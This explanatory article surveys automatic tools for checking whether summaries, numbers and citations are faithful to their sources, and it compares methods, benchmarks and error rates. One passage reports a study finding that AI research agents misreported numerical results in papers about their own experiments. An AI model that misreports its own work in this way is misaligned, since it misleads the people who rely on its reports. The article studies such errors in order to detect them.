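Checking a long report by hand can take as long as writing it, so it makes sense to automate as much of the comparison as possible. A checker takes a source and generated text, and returns a verdict or a score on whether the source supports the text. It tests faithfulness to the source rather than factuality, so it will pass text that accurately copies a wrong figure from the source.

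### From a summary to a verdict

The software first splits the summary into claims, usually by prompting a language model. The opening sentence of the bad fund summary ("The fund, founded in 1998, returned 4.2% in 2025, beating its benchmark") contains three claims, and a single verdict on the whole sentence wouldn't show which of them was wrong.

Next, the software rewrites each claim so it makes sense on its own. "Beating its benchmark" becomes "The fund beat its benchmark in 2025". This step can introduce errors. If the rewrite attached the wrong year, the checker would report a fault in a claim the summary never made.

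The software then looks for passages in the source that are relevant to each claim. It can use all of a two-sentence source but has to search a 200-page report. One common method is BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight. If the search misses the right passage, a faithful claim will look unsupported.

The checker compares each claim with the passages. If the claim must be true whenever the passages are, the passages entail it and the verdict is "supported". If the claim must be false, the verdict is "contradicted". Otherwise, it is "not found". The software then combines the verdicts, perhaps by reporting the share of supported claims or by failing any summary with even one unsupported claim.

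If every step works, the fund summary produces these verdicts:

| Claim | Verdict | Error caught? |
|---|---|---|
| The fund was founded in 1998 | Not found | Yes, the addition |
| The fund returned 4.2% in 2025 | Supported | No, the omission of "before fees" gets through |
| The fund beat its benchmark in 2025 | Contradicted | Yes, the contradiction |
| The manager will cut the fund's annual fee to 0.7% in 2026 | Not found, if the checker is strict | Perhaps, the lost condition |
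| Marlow and Adeyemi recommend the cut in "Fee Pressure in Active Funds" (2024) | Not found | Only partly, the fabricated reference |

The software misses the omission because every claim in the table came from the summary. The summary leaves out the words "before fees", so no claim includes them, and the claim of a 4.2% return passes because the source reports that figure.

The verdict on the fee cut depends on how strict the checker is. In the source, the cut is "subject to approval", which doesn't entail that it will happen, but a lenient checker may pass the claim because everything else in it matches. The verdict on the reference is correct, but it can't show that the paper is invented, because the fund text wouldn't mention a real paper either.

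The first two steps, splitting and rewriting claims, may matter less for accuracy than they appear to. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 split or rewrite claims before passing them to ten checkers. Splitting changed the checkers' average scores by at most half a point out of 100, and rewriting never raised them. But the test started with individual claims. Splitting still helps someone checking a whole report, because it shows which words to fix.

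### Why shared words are a poor guide

For years, researchers mostly graded summaries with ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words a generated summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. In its simplest form,

$$\text{ROUGE-1 recall} = \frac{\text{words in the reference summary that also appear in the generated one}}{\text{all words in the reference summary}}$$

Suppose the reference summary is "The fund returned 4.2% in 2025, trailing its benchmark". A summary that replaces "trailing" with "beating" shares eight of the nine words and scores 89% for word overlap, although it reverses the result. "At 4.2%, performance fell short of the index" is correct but scores 22%, because it shares only "the" and "4.2%".

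The formula doesn't use the source. As Katwe and colleagues point out, a summary can therefore score well by repeating a detail that is in the reference summary but not in the source. This is a realistic risk, since the BBC journalists' summaries described earlier often added background.

General similarity of meaning is a poor measure of whether a summary is consistent with its source. Software can measure this similarity with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. *Focus On Facts* (2026) measured the similarity between news articles and 1,600 summaries of them, then compared it with experts' ratings of how consistent the summaries were with the articles. The correlation was only 0.21, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A version trained to detect changes in facts did worse, at 0.02, probably because it gave faithful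 summaries lower scores for leaving things out.

Word overlap works better when there is one short right answer. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) found that word overlap correlated strongly with human ratings of short answers but not of long ones. A prompted language model that rated short answers from 0 to 5 had the highest correlation, at 0.815.

### Entailment scores

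The first widely used alternatives used models trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. These early checkers are now mainly of historical interest, but many newer ones build on the same idea. FactCC (2020) judges whether each summary sentence is consistent with the source, yes or no. Katwe and colleagues note that a yes-or-no verdict can't distinguish a loose paraphrase from a complete invention.

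SummaC (2022) produces a graded score by comparing every sentence of the summary with every sentence of the source. If $E_{ij}$ is the probability that source sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$, and the summary has $m$ sentences, the simplest version of the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{i} E_{ij}$$

For each summary sentence, the software keeps only the highest score that any source sentence gives it, then averages those scores over the summary.

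Both operations can mislead. Taking the highest score assumes that one source sentence is enough to support each summary sentence. "The fund lagged its benchmark in 2025 and plans to lower its fee, subject to approval" is faithful, but it combines two source sentences, and neither entails all of it. Splitting the summary into claims avoids this problem. Averaging can hide a serious error. If nine sentences score 0.98 and a tenth scores 0.02, the average is still 0.88.

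Some researchers still use small entailment models because they need little computing power. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used one to score 1,800 summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The software compared each summary sentence with the whole trial record, rather than with one sentence of the record at a time, and reported both the average probability of entailment and the share of sentences scoring above 0.5. The second figure makes it easier to find the sentences that need attention, but it counts a sentence scoring 0.51 as a pass and one scoring 0.49 as a failure.

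### Asking both texts the same question

Question-based methods, such as FEQA (2020) and QAFactEval (2022), turn the comparison into a reading test. The software picks out names, dates and numbers in the summary and writes a question for each. It answers the questions once from the summary and once from the source, then compares the answers. With $q$ questions, a basic score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\text{match}(a_k, b_k)$$

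where $a_k$ is the answer from the summary, $b_k$ is the answer from the source, and the match runs from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for identical ones.

The question "When was the fund founded?" gets the answer "1998" from the summary but no answer from the source, which shows that the summary added the date. "What will the annual fee be in 2026?" could get "0.7%" from both, so the software would miss the condition that the summary left out. The result depends heavily on which questions the software writes. A badly worded question, or a wrong answer to a good one, can also make a correct summary look wrong.

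In a newer approach, a judge model, which is a general language model prompted to act as a checker, answers a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about the summary. The list in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* includes whether the summary adds a cause that the source doesn't give and whether it describes a planned action as already done. A fixed list is more likely to catch a condition that the summary leaves out, because someone anticipated that kind of error.

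### What share of the claims has support?

FActScore (2023) uses the split into claims directly. Its basic score is the share of claims that the source supports:

$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of claims}}$$

The bad fund summary has five claims. A strict checker would find support for only one and score the summary 20%. A checker that also accepted the claim of an unconditional fee cut would score it 40%. Every claim counts equally, so an unsupported founding date lowers the score as much as the false claim that the fund beat its benchmark.

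The score also rewards saying very little. The summary "The fund had a benchmark" would get 100%. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) therefore combines the share of claims with support, $P$, with the share of the source's facts that the text covers, $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a summary makes one correct claim and leaves out the source's other four facts, precision ($P$) is 1, recall ($R$) is 0.2 and $F_1$ is 0.33. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* found that adding coverage to the score changed the ranking of the systems it tested. It had a complete list of the facts each text could cover. Such a list is easy to get from a database, but hard to produce for a 200-page report, where people may disagree about which facts matter.

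### Trained checkers and judge models

Developers can train a small model just to check claims or prompt a large general-purpose one. AlignScore (2023), a small trained checker, has 355 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. According to Si and colleagues, it was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven language tasks. MiniCheck (2024) is larger, at 7 billion parameters, but was trained on only 35,000 examples, which a larger language model generated.

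HHEM is the family of checkers behind Vectara's leaderboard. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the 2024 version. Vectara started from a small Microsoft language model, trained it to judge whether one text entails another, then trained it further on summaries. HHEM returns only a score from 0 to 1, which doesn't show a reviewer where the problem is.

FaithLens, from December 2025, writes an explanation with each verdict. Its developers had the DeepSeek-V3.2 model write a verdict and an explanation for each of 52,000 public examples that already had correct labels. They discarded examples where DeepSeek's verdict was wrong or where its explanation didn't make a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, more confident of the right answer. These filters and one for variety left 28,000 examples, which they used to train Llama-3.1-8B as a checker. A second round of training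 rewarded the checker for correct verdicts and for explanations that led a copy of Llama without this training to the right verdict.

Si and colleagues compared FaithLens with 14 other checkers on 12 sets of claims, and some of the results are below. Each score, out of 100, averages a checker's performance on supported and unsupported claims, so a checker can't do well by passing everything.

| Checker | Type | Average score | Cost of 1,200 checks |
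|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | Trained | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | Judge model | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | Judge model | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | Judge model | 83.0 | $11.40 |
| o3 | Judge model | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| MiniCheck | Trained | 80.7 | Not reported |
| AlignScore | Trained | 75.6 | Not reported |

At these prices, checking a report of 100 claims would cost about $1.30 with GPT-5.2 and less than a cent with FaithLens. Both cost far less than a reviewer's time, so price matters mainly to companies that check very large amounts of text. Confidentiality may be a better reason to choose a small checker, because a bank or hospital can run one on its own computers.

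FaithLens's 0.3-point lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to matter, and was reported by FaithLens's own developers. On the four sets of summaries, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning beat FaithLens by about half a point on average. Newer general models have since appeared and may well do better. Still, the comparison shows that a small trained model could match the large general models of its time on this task.

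FaithLens gives only two verdicts, so it groups claims that the source contradicts with claims that it didn't find there. Two verdicts are enough to decide whether a sentence needs attention, but not what the reviewer should do next. A contradicted claim needs correcting, whereas one the checker didn't find may only need a source.

Judge models are more flexible because a user can change their instructions without retraining them. Their accuracy varies with the model. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the open model Qwen3-32B disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of summary sentences, depending on the set, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%.

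### Numbers

Numerical claims seem the easiest to check because software can compare numbers exactly. If the source is a database and each claim corresponds to one entry, simple rules are enough. *VERITYGATE* (2026) reports checking 14 such claims in about 9 millionths of a second, far less time than a model takes to write them.

Software has difficulty telling which entry a number refers to. A summary of the fund text could correctly say that the fund lagged its benchmark by 0.9 percentage points, because 5.1 minus 4.2 is 0.9. A search of the source for "0.9" finds a match, but the match is the annual fee. The same search would also pass the false claim that the fund beat its benchmark by 0.9 points.

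Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied papers that AI research agents had written about their own experiments. Annotators tried to trace 211 reported results to the agents' files. They found no proper support for 53, but 47 of those numbers appeared in the files as a different quantity. In one case, an agent had reported a time of 1.57 seconds as a multiplier of 1.57.

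Their simplest check looks for any number in the files that rounds to the one in the paper. A reported value $v$ with $d$ decimal places matches a file value $u$ if

$$|\lambda u - v| \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\times 10^{-d}$$

The scaling factor $\lambda$ is normally 1. For percentages, the software also tries 100, so that 0.0418 in a spreadsheet matches "4.2%" in the text. The check passed every properly supported number, but also 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones.

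A stricter version compares the words around the number in the paper, $C$, with the words that label the number in the file, $E$:

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

The score is a fraction. Its numerator counts the words that the two texts share, and its denominator lowers the score when either text has many words that don't match. The software certifies a number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of ten slightly different numbers, which guards against coincidences.

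In one paper, an agent reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. A file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, so the software certified the reported number. Another paper contained a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the software didn't certify the result. The annotators agreed with both decisions.

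The strict check certified 85 numbers, 78 of which had proper support. The annotators could also trace 80 of the 126 numbers it didn't certify. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to check a number, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence and asked it to judge each number. It accepted 95% of the supported numbers but also 19 of the 47 that belonged to something else. They suggest using the rules to certify as many numbers as possible, then using the judge model to sort the rest for human review.

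### Three checks for every reference

The fund text can neither confirm nor rule out a paper by Marlow and Adeyemi, so references need their own check. It involves three questions, which software answers with very different degrees of confidence:

| Question | What software can do | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | Look it up in databases | Near matches, and works that the databases don't cover |
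| Does it contain the quotation? | Search the full text for the words | Whether the context changes their meaning |
| Does it support the claim? | Score the claim against the cited passage | Most cases that aren't obvious |

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) describes a typical procedure for the first question. If a reference has a DOI, a permanent identifier, the software looks it up in OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research. If not, it searches for the title and picks the best match from the top ten results by title, first author and year. A language model with web search handles the unclear cases. Two experts agreed with 93% of the results in a sample of 200.

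Looking up only the DOI catches few errors. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested methods of checking references on examples with known faults. One lookup exposes a DOI that leads nowhere. Detecting a real DOI attached to the wrong title, or real authors attached to an invented title, requires comparing several fields. The hardest cases include a title that differs from a real one by a word or two, and a completely invented but realistic paper like Marlow and Adeyemi's.

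| Method | Faulty references caught | Correct references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without lookups | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1, without lookups | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1, with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Database comparison by fixed rules, then Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99.0% | 3.7% |

GPT-5.1 raised more false alarms when it had access to databases, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. The combination in the last row did much better, but Kim and colleagues developed the rule-based tool alongside the test and treat its result as an upper limit. Most of the correct references were to papers at major machine-learning conferences, which a model may remember from training, so Sonnet's result without lookups probably wouldn't carry over to an obscure government report.

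*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five available tools on 104 references from three documents. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 problem references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged fewer good references, 20, but caught only 18 of the problem ones. Some false alarms occur because software misreads a reference in a PDF before looking it up in a database, and others because each database covers only part of what people publish. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a model with web search found that 8 of 75 references labelled as hallucinated were real.

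A third label, "unresolved", can reduce these mistakes. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) labels a reference as existing if its match score is at least 0.85, fabricated if it is below 0.60, and unresolved in between. In a hand-checked sample, 97% of the "existing" labels and 88% of the "fabricated" ones were right. A person has to look up the unresolved references, but that is a much shorter list than the whole bibliography.

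Legal citations are easier to parse because they follow strict formats. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* can find every case citation in a block of text and look each one up among about 18 million in the CourtListener database. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a trial in which a tool that uses this database flagged the reviewer's invented cases, but also some real ones that had only a Westlaw number or an abbreviated name. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that AI agents are getting better at checking citations but that lack of access to legal materials still limits them.

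The lookup also has to check that the name and number belong to the same case, or it would pass the invented case in *Ayinde* that had a real case's number.

#### Checking a quotation

Software that has the full text of a work can answer most questions about a quotation by searching the text for the same sequence of characters (string matching). It should first remove differences in line breaks, hyphenation and the style of quotation marks, or it will miss genuine matches. If it finds no exact match, it can look for the passage that would need the fewest changes to become the quotation.

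Such a search would have exposed the false quotation from *Amato* in Deloitte's report. A search for near matches could have shown which words were invented in the Lee McIntyre quotation in *The Future of Truth*. The main obstacle is that many books and articles are behind paywalls.

A quotation can match its source and still mislead. For example, a judge may set out a lawyer's argument before rejecting it, and searching for the quoted words can't show whose view they express. Some legal products check for this separately. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) describes a tool that checks court filings for misdescribed authority, as well as invented citations and altered quotations.

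#### Checking support

Software can also check whether a cited work supports a claim, just as it checks whether a source supports a summary. Ideally, the citation points to a page or paragraph. If it gives only the title of a 300-page book, the software has to find the relevant passage first and may find the wrong one.

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, compared checkers on 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages. AttrScore-3B, a small trained model, accepted 90% of the supported claims and caught 54% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o accepted only 46% of the supported claims but caught 92% of the unsupported ones.

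Most of that difference comes from the cutoff score each checker uses to count a claim as supported. Goo and colleagues compared the checkers without a fixed cutoff by measuring how often a randomly chosen supported claim would score higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. This happened 88% of the time for AttrScore-3B and 87% for GPT-4o, so the small model separated good citations from bad ones about as well as GPT-4o did. The choice of cutoff has a large effect on published figures. On one set of AI-written answers, the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18% depending on the checker.

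An organisation can set the line itself if it has examples that people have labelled. Suppose it collects $n$ citations known to be unsupported, runs the checker on them and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. To miss no more than a share $\alpha$ of future unsupported citations, on average, it flags everything that scores at or below the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

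The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and a target of missing at most 10%, $k$ is 90, so the 90th-lowest score becomes the cutoff. The guarantee holds only if future unsupported citations resemble the examples. It also doesn't limit false alarms, so a weak checker can meet the target by flagging many good citations.

Goo and colleagues' software also tries to repair the references it flags. It uses BM25 to find a more suitable passage among those the tool had already retrieved, then runs the checker again before changing the reference. This is useful when the claim is right but the reference is wrong. However, if the model wrote the claim from memory, finding a source afterwards could hide that.

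### Looking for what is missing

To find an omission, software has to start from the source. One way is to reverse the question-based method by writing questions from the source and trying to answer them from the summary. The question "Is the 4.2% return before or after fees?" has a clear answer in the fund text but none in the summary, which reveals the omission that the first pipeline missed.

The software still has to choose which questions to ask. Lin and Welch's system for checking summaries of hospital records first uses clinicians' past summaries to rank the sentences in the record by importance. It then checks whether the new summary covers the top sentences and shows the reviewer any it leaves out. A longer list of top sentences catches more omissions but takes longer to review.

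Asking a judge model whether anything is missing works badly. Fox and colleagues tested this by removing a known fact from clinical notes. The best of eight basic designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes, hardly better than chance. They suggest that the open question gives the model nothing to check, whereas an added or altered statement appears in the note.

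One method finds omissions in a consultation note by checking it for specific facts. A model first reads the transcript of the consultation, without seeing the note, and lists the facts the transcript establishes. Another step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance, leaving about 38. The software then checks whether each fact appears in the note, and flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

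The longer procedure of listing and checking caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt that told a reasoning model to do the same caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, for about 5 cents a note. Both methods missed most of the notes with omissions. The longer procedure cost roughly ten times as much when each consultation had one note, but its flags include the missing fact. A reviewer can act much faster on "the note doesn't record the penicillin allergy" than on a low score.

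The rule for flagging a note mattered as much as the list of facts. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. The gap is small because one missing fact barely changes an average over 38. A smaller test compared two rules using the same verdicts and at the same rate of false alarms. Flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, while a cut-off on average coverage caught 7.6%.

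Karkehabadi and colleagues take a less direct approach that doesn't search the summary for the fact at all. They change one fact in the source, leave the summary alone, and measure how much less likely a language model finds the summary. If $\ell(S \mid X)$ is the average log-probability of the words in summary $S$ given source $X$, and $X'$ is the altered source, the measure is

$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

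For the fund, the software might change "before fees" to "after fees". A summary that included "before fees" should become noticeably less likely, giving a large $\Delta$. The likelihood of a summary that said only "returned 4.2%" should hardly change, which suggests that it left the detail out.

This method distinguished summaries with an omission from those without one better than an entailment model did in a test on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary included a chosen fact and the other left it out. Each method was scored by the chance that it would give a randomly chosen summary with the omission a higher omission score than one without it, so random guessing would score 50%. This method scored between 76% and 83%, depending on the language model, when its results were averaged over several altered sources, while the entailment model scored 64%.

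However, the measure also responds to changes in wording that don't change the meaning. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted that effect from the version with a single altered source, the result fell to between 59% and 62%. Someone also has to choose which fact to test, so the method can only confirm omissions that someone already suspects.

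## How far can automatic checks be trusted?

A checker can pass an unsupported claim, which lets an error reach the reader, or flag a claim that the source supports, which wastes a reviewer's time. Even when a checker is fairly accurate, most of its flags can be false alarms, because most claims in a typical report are supported.

### What a flag is worth

Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that a checker flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. If 5% of a report's claims are unsupported, a checker that passes everything is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than tossing a coin. A checker's precision is the share of its flags that are right.

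Suppose a report has 200 claims, 10 of them unsupported, and a checker has a sensitivity and a specificity of 84%. On average, it sorts the claims like this:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 unsupported claims | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| 190 supported claims | 30.4 | 159.6 |

Only about one in five of the automatic check's flags is correct, and the check misses one or two errors. False alarms outnumber real errors because the report has 19 times as many supported claims as unsupported ones.

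The flags are still useful. At four minutes per claim, a reviewer needs about two and a half hours to check all 39 flagged claims, instead of more than 13 for the whole report. Checking 39 random claims would take just as long and find about two errors instead of eight. But the reviewer can't assume the unflagged claims are correct. If the checker's mistakes are independent, it has only about a 17% chance of flagging all ten errors.

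Precision depends on how common errors are. If $s$ is the sensitivity, $c$ the specificity and $u$ the share of claims that are unsupported, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{su}{su + (1-c)(1-u)}$$

If 30% of claims are unsupported, 69% of a checker's flags are correct, but if 1% are unsupported, only 5% of the same checker's flags are. So if a company switches to a model that makes fewer unsupported claims and keeps its old checker, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms. A reviewer who has dismissed nineteen false alarms may well dismiss the next flag without checking it, even if it is correct.

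False alarms also distort published error rates. The checker in the example flags 19% of the claims, although only 5% are unsupported. If $f$ is the share flagged, the true share is

$$u = \frac{f - (1-c)}{s + c - 1}$$

which gives (0.194 − 0.16) / 0.68, or 5%. Vectara's leaderboard publishes the share of summaries its checker flags, without this correction. In October 2026 that share was between 6.5% and 19.2% for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*. Correcting those figures would require the checker's sensitivity and specificity on the same kind of text.

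### Summaries that checkers disagree about

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) designed *FaithBench* to collect hard cases. They ran five popular checkers on summaries from Vectara's leaderboard and kept the articles whose summaries most often produced conflicting results. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, then labelled 660 summaries written by ten models.

The best of 12 checkers, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 45%. These scores are low partly because the team chose summaries on which checkers disagreed, and when five checkers split three to two, at most three of them can be right. But the team didn't use the MiniCheck models to choose the summaries, and the best of those models still scored only 55%. All these checkers are now old, and the scores don't measure how well they worked on ordinary summaries.

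FaithJudge, described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, did much better on a later version of the same set, with 750 summaries of 75 articles. Before judging a summary, the judge model receives the other nine summaries of that article, with notes from people on which words lack support and why. With these notes, OpenAI's o3-mini flagged 322 of 396 clearly bad summaries (81%) and passed 176 of 203 good ones (87%), for a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. Its best balanced accuracy without the notes was 68.8%.

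Part of the gain probably comes from models making similar mistakes on the same article, so that notes on nine summaries help reveal the error in the tenth. This works for a leaderboard, which reuses its articles, but a bank summarising a new filing has no annotated summaries of it. Examples from other texts seem to help much less. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model three examples that it had previously got wrong. Its $F_1$ score, which here combines precision and sensitivity, went from 0.617 to 0.628 on one set of answers and from 0.694 to 0.692 on another. They used a different judge, so the comparison with FaithJudge is rough.

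The 84% also leaves out 151 borderline summaries. Annotators labelled 84 of these "benign", meaning the summary added something that wasn't in the article but was supported by common knowledge. The other 67 were "questionable", meaning people might disagree about whether they contained a hallucination. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the benign summaries and 38 of the questionable ones.

### When the human labels are wrong

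All these scores are measured against human labels, but people miss errors too. Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was sometimes as low as 0 in the first round, but rose to about 0.75 for the clear-cut labels after the annotators discussed their differences. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators, who individually were right only about 77% of the time. When two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

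In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) tested how much such mistakes affect a checker's score. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check news summaries from two older collections, QAGS-C and SummEval. Two team members then rejudged summaries where the two models and the original label didn't all agree, covering all 41 such cases in QAGS-C and 100 of the 242 in SummEval.

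When both models disagreed with the original label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS-C and 55 of 63 from SummEval. The new labels raised both models' accuracy:

| Model and collection | Original labels | After adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, QAGS-C | 86.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, QAGS-C | 87.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini, SummEval | 88.7% | About 91.0% |
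| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SummEval | 86.9% | About 90.7% |

The SummEval figures assume that the 142 unexamined conflicts would have turned out like the 100 examined ones.

A short formula explains why the effect can be so large. If a checker is right with probability $a$, and a share $e$ of the labels are wrong for unrelated reasons, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

The adjudicators changed 22 of the 235 labels in QAGS-C, or 9.4%. With that many wrong labels, a checker that is right 96.2% of the time would appear right about 87.5% of the time, very close to Gemini's original score.

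However, the study may overstate the models' accuracy. The adjudicators saw each model's verdict and explanation, which could have swayed them. When they couldn't agree, the models' verdicts counted as votes. They also never reopened a case where both models matched the original label, so any mistake shared by the label and both models stayed in the data.

Wrong labels can also make a checker look more accurate than it is. When Chen and colleagues treated a judge model's verdicts as the correct answers, a version of that judge with three examples added to its prompt scored 93.0% for accuracy, compared with 73.8% against human labels. A software company that tests its checker on labels from a similar model may therefore publish a high score that is weak evidence of the checker's accuracy.

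### How good are the checkers of 2026?

The best current checkers have a balanced accuracy of about 80% on LLM-AggreFact, a public test with 29,320 claims from eleven datasets. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.5% for GauntletScore, which their company sells, and an almost identical score for the best rival. GauntletScore combines verdicts from three commercial models, two of which scored 77.9% and 77.3% alone.

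Similar scores can hide different habits. Applied to the report with 10 unsupported claims among 200, the average rates from this test would give:

| Checker | Unsupported claims flagged (of 10) | Supported claims flagged (of 190) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 7.7 | 34.4 | 18% |
| Reader A | 6.7 | 20.7 | 24% |
| Reader B | 6.6 | 22.0 | 23% |

GauntletScore finds about one more error than Reader A, but also raises about 14 more false alarms. At four minutes a check, reviewing these extra flags takes about an hour, which is easy to justify for a court filing but less so for an internal memo.

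Results vary widely between the eleven collections. In one collection, of summaries of full-length news articles, Reader A caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. GauntletScore caught 33, often by checking a summary one sentence at a time and isolating a single wrong detail. With so few unsupported summaries, the size of GauntletScore's lead is uncertain. The labels are also public, so any of these models may have been trained on them.

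Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the accounting firm PwC found the opposite tendency in eight judge models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, they planted errors in a long report with web references. One altered claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum, although the cited textbook called it infinite. The judges rejected at least 86% of the altered claims, even for the subtlest kinds of edit, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the claims that the cited page supported.

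Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Chen and colleagues found that a checker trained for the task scored 0.996 on errors a model made on request, but only about 0.67 on errors models made by accident. A buyer should therefore ask whether a checker's advertised accuracy was measured on planted or natural errors. The PwC judges also had strict instructions to fail any claim whose facts were missing from the page.

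More expensive judges don't reliably check claims better. Judge prices in the PwC study varied by a factor of 49, yet the differences between judges in checking factual support were within the margin of error. Giving the judge the source matters far more. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact and found balanced accuracy between 78% and 80% with the source, and between 57% and 59% without it.

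In one of their examples, an assistant had replied that its sources didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge model given only this cautious answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also received the sources, it found a price range of $100 to $300 per square foot in them and flagged the answer. Asking a chatbot "Is this summary accurate?" without attaching the document therefore checks very little.

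### Judges that repeat the writer's mistakes

If a model misreads a table while writing a summary, a judge from the same family may misread it in the same way. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models grading other models' answers marked wrong answers as right when they would have given the same wrong answer. They therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company or family. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns of the same problem when one GPT model checks clinical text written by another.

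Giving the judge access to the source should reduce some of these shared errors. If both models learned a fund's founding date in training, the judge can still find that the date isn't in the document. The source helps less when both models misinterpret it, for example by reading "(3.1)" as a positive cash flow.

Style can also affect a verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reviews research that found judge models tend to prefer their own outputs, wordy or stylised answers, and text that appeals to authority. They also mark down expressions of uncertainty, so a faithful summary sentence that includes "subject to approval" might score lower than one that drops the condition. Much of this research asked judges to rate answers in general, so the effect may be weaker when they only check whether a passage supports a claim. Judges also don't always favour their own outputs. In a FaithJudge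 test, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second for faithfulness, while two other judges ranked it first.

### Long, scattered and specialist sources

Checkers become less accurate as the source gets longer. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a judge model's $F_1$ score fell from 0.712 on sources under 1,000 characters to 0.621 on those over 5,000. A specially trained checker fell from 0.725 to 0.504. Five thousand characters is about 800 words, so accuracy may well be even lower on a 200-page filing.

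Finding the relevant passages first can help an automatic checker. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge kept 98% of its sensitivity when given only the most relevant 11% of a source, while placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered its sensitivity by 2 to 5 percentage points. But the relevant passages are harder to find when the evidence is scattered. For example, a checker may need five annual reports to confirm that a fund lagged its benchmark in three of the past five years.

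In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested six models on claims about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Accuracy fell when the models had to find the evidence in longer or multiple sources. All six were also worse at checking claims that directly answered the user's question than at checking supplementary ones. A good average can therefore hide weak performance on the claims readers care about most.

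Automatic checks also make many errors on specialist subjects. On ExpertQA, a dataset in LLM-AggreFact built from experts' questions, the leading systems have a balanced accuracy of only about 60%. *HalluPeer* (2026), which tests checkers on reviews of scientific papers, reports that judge models fail on errors that take technical understanding to detect. For example, a general model may accept a summary that names the wrong statistical test, because the wrong name also fits the sentence.

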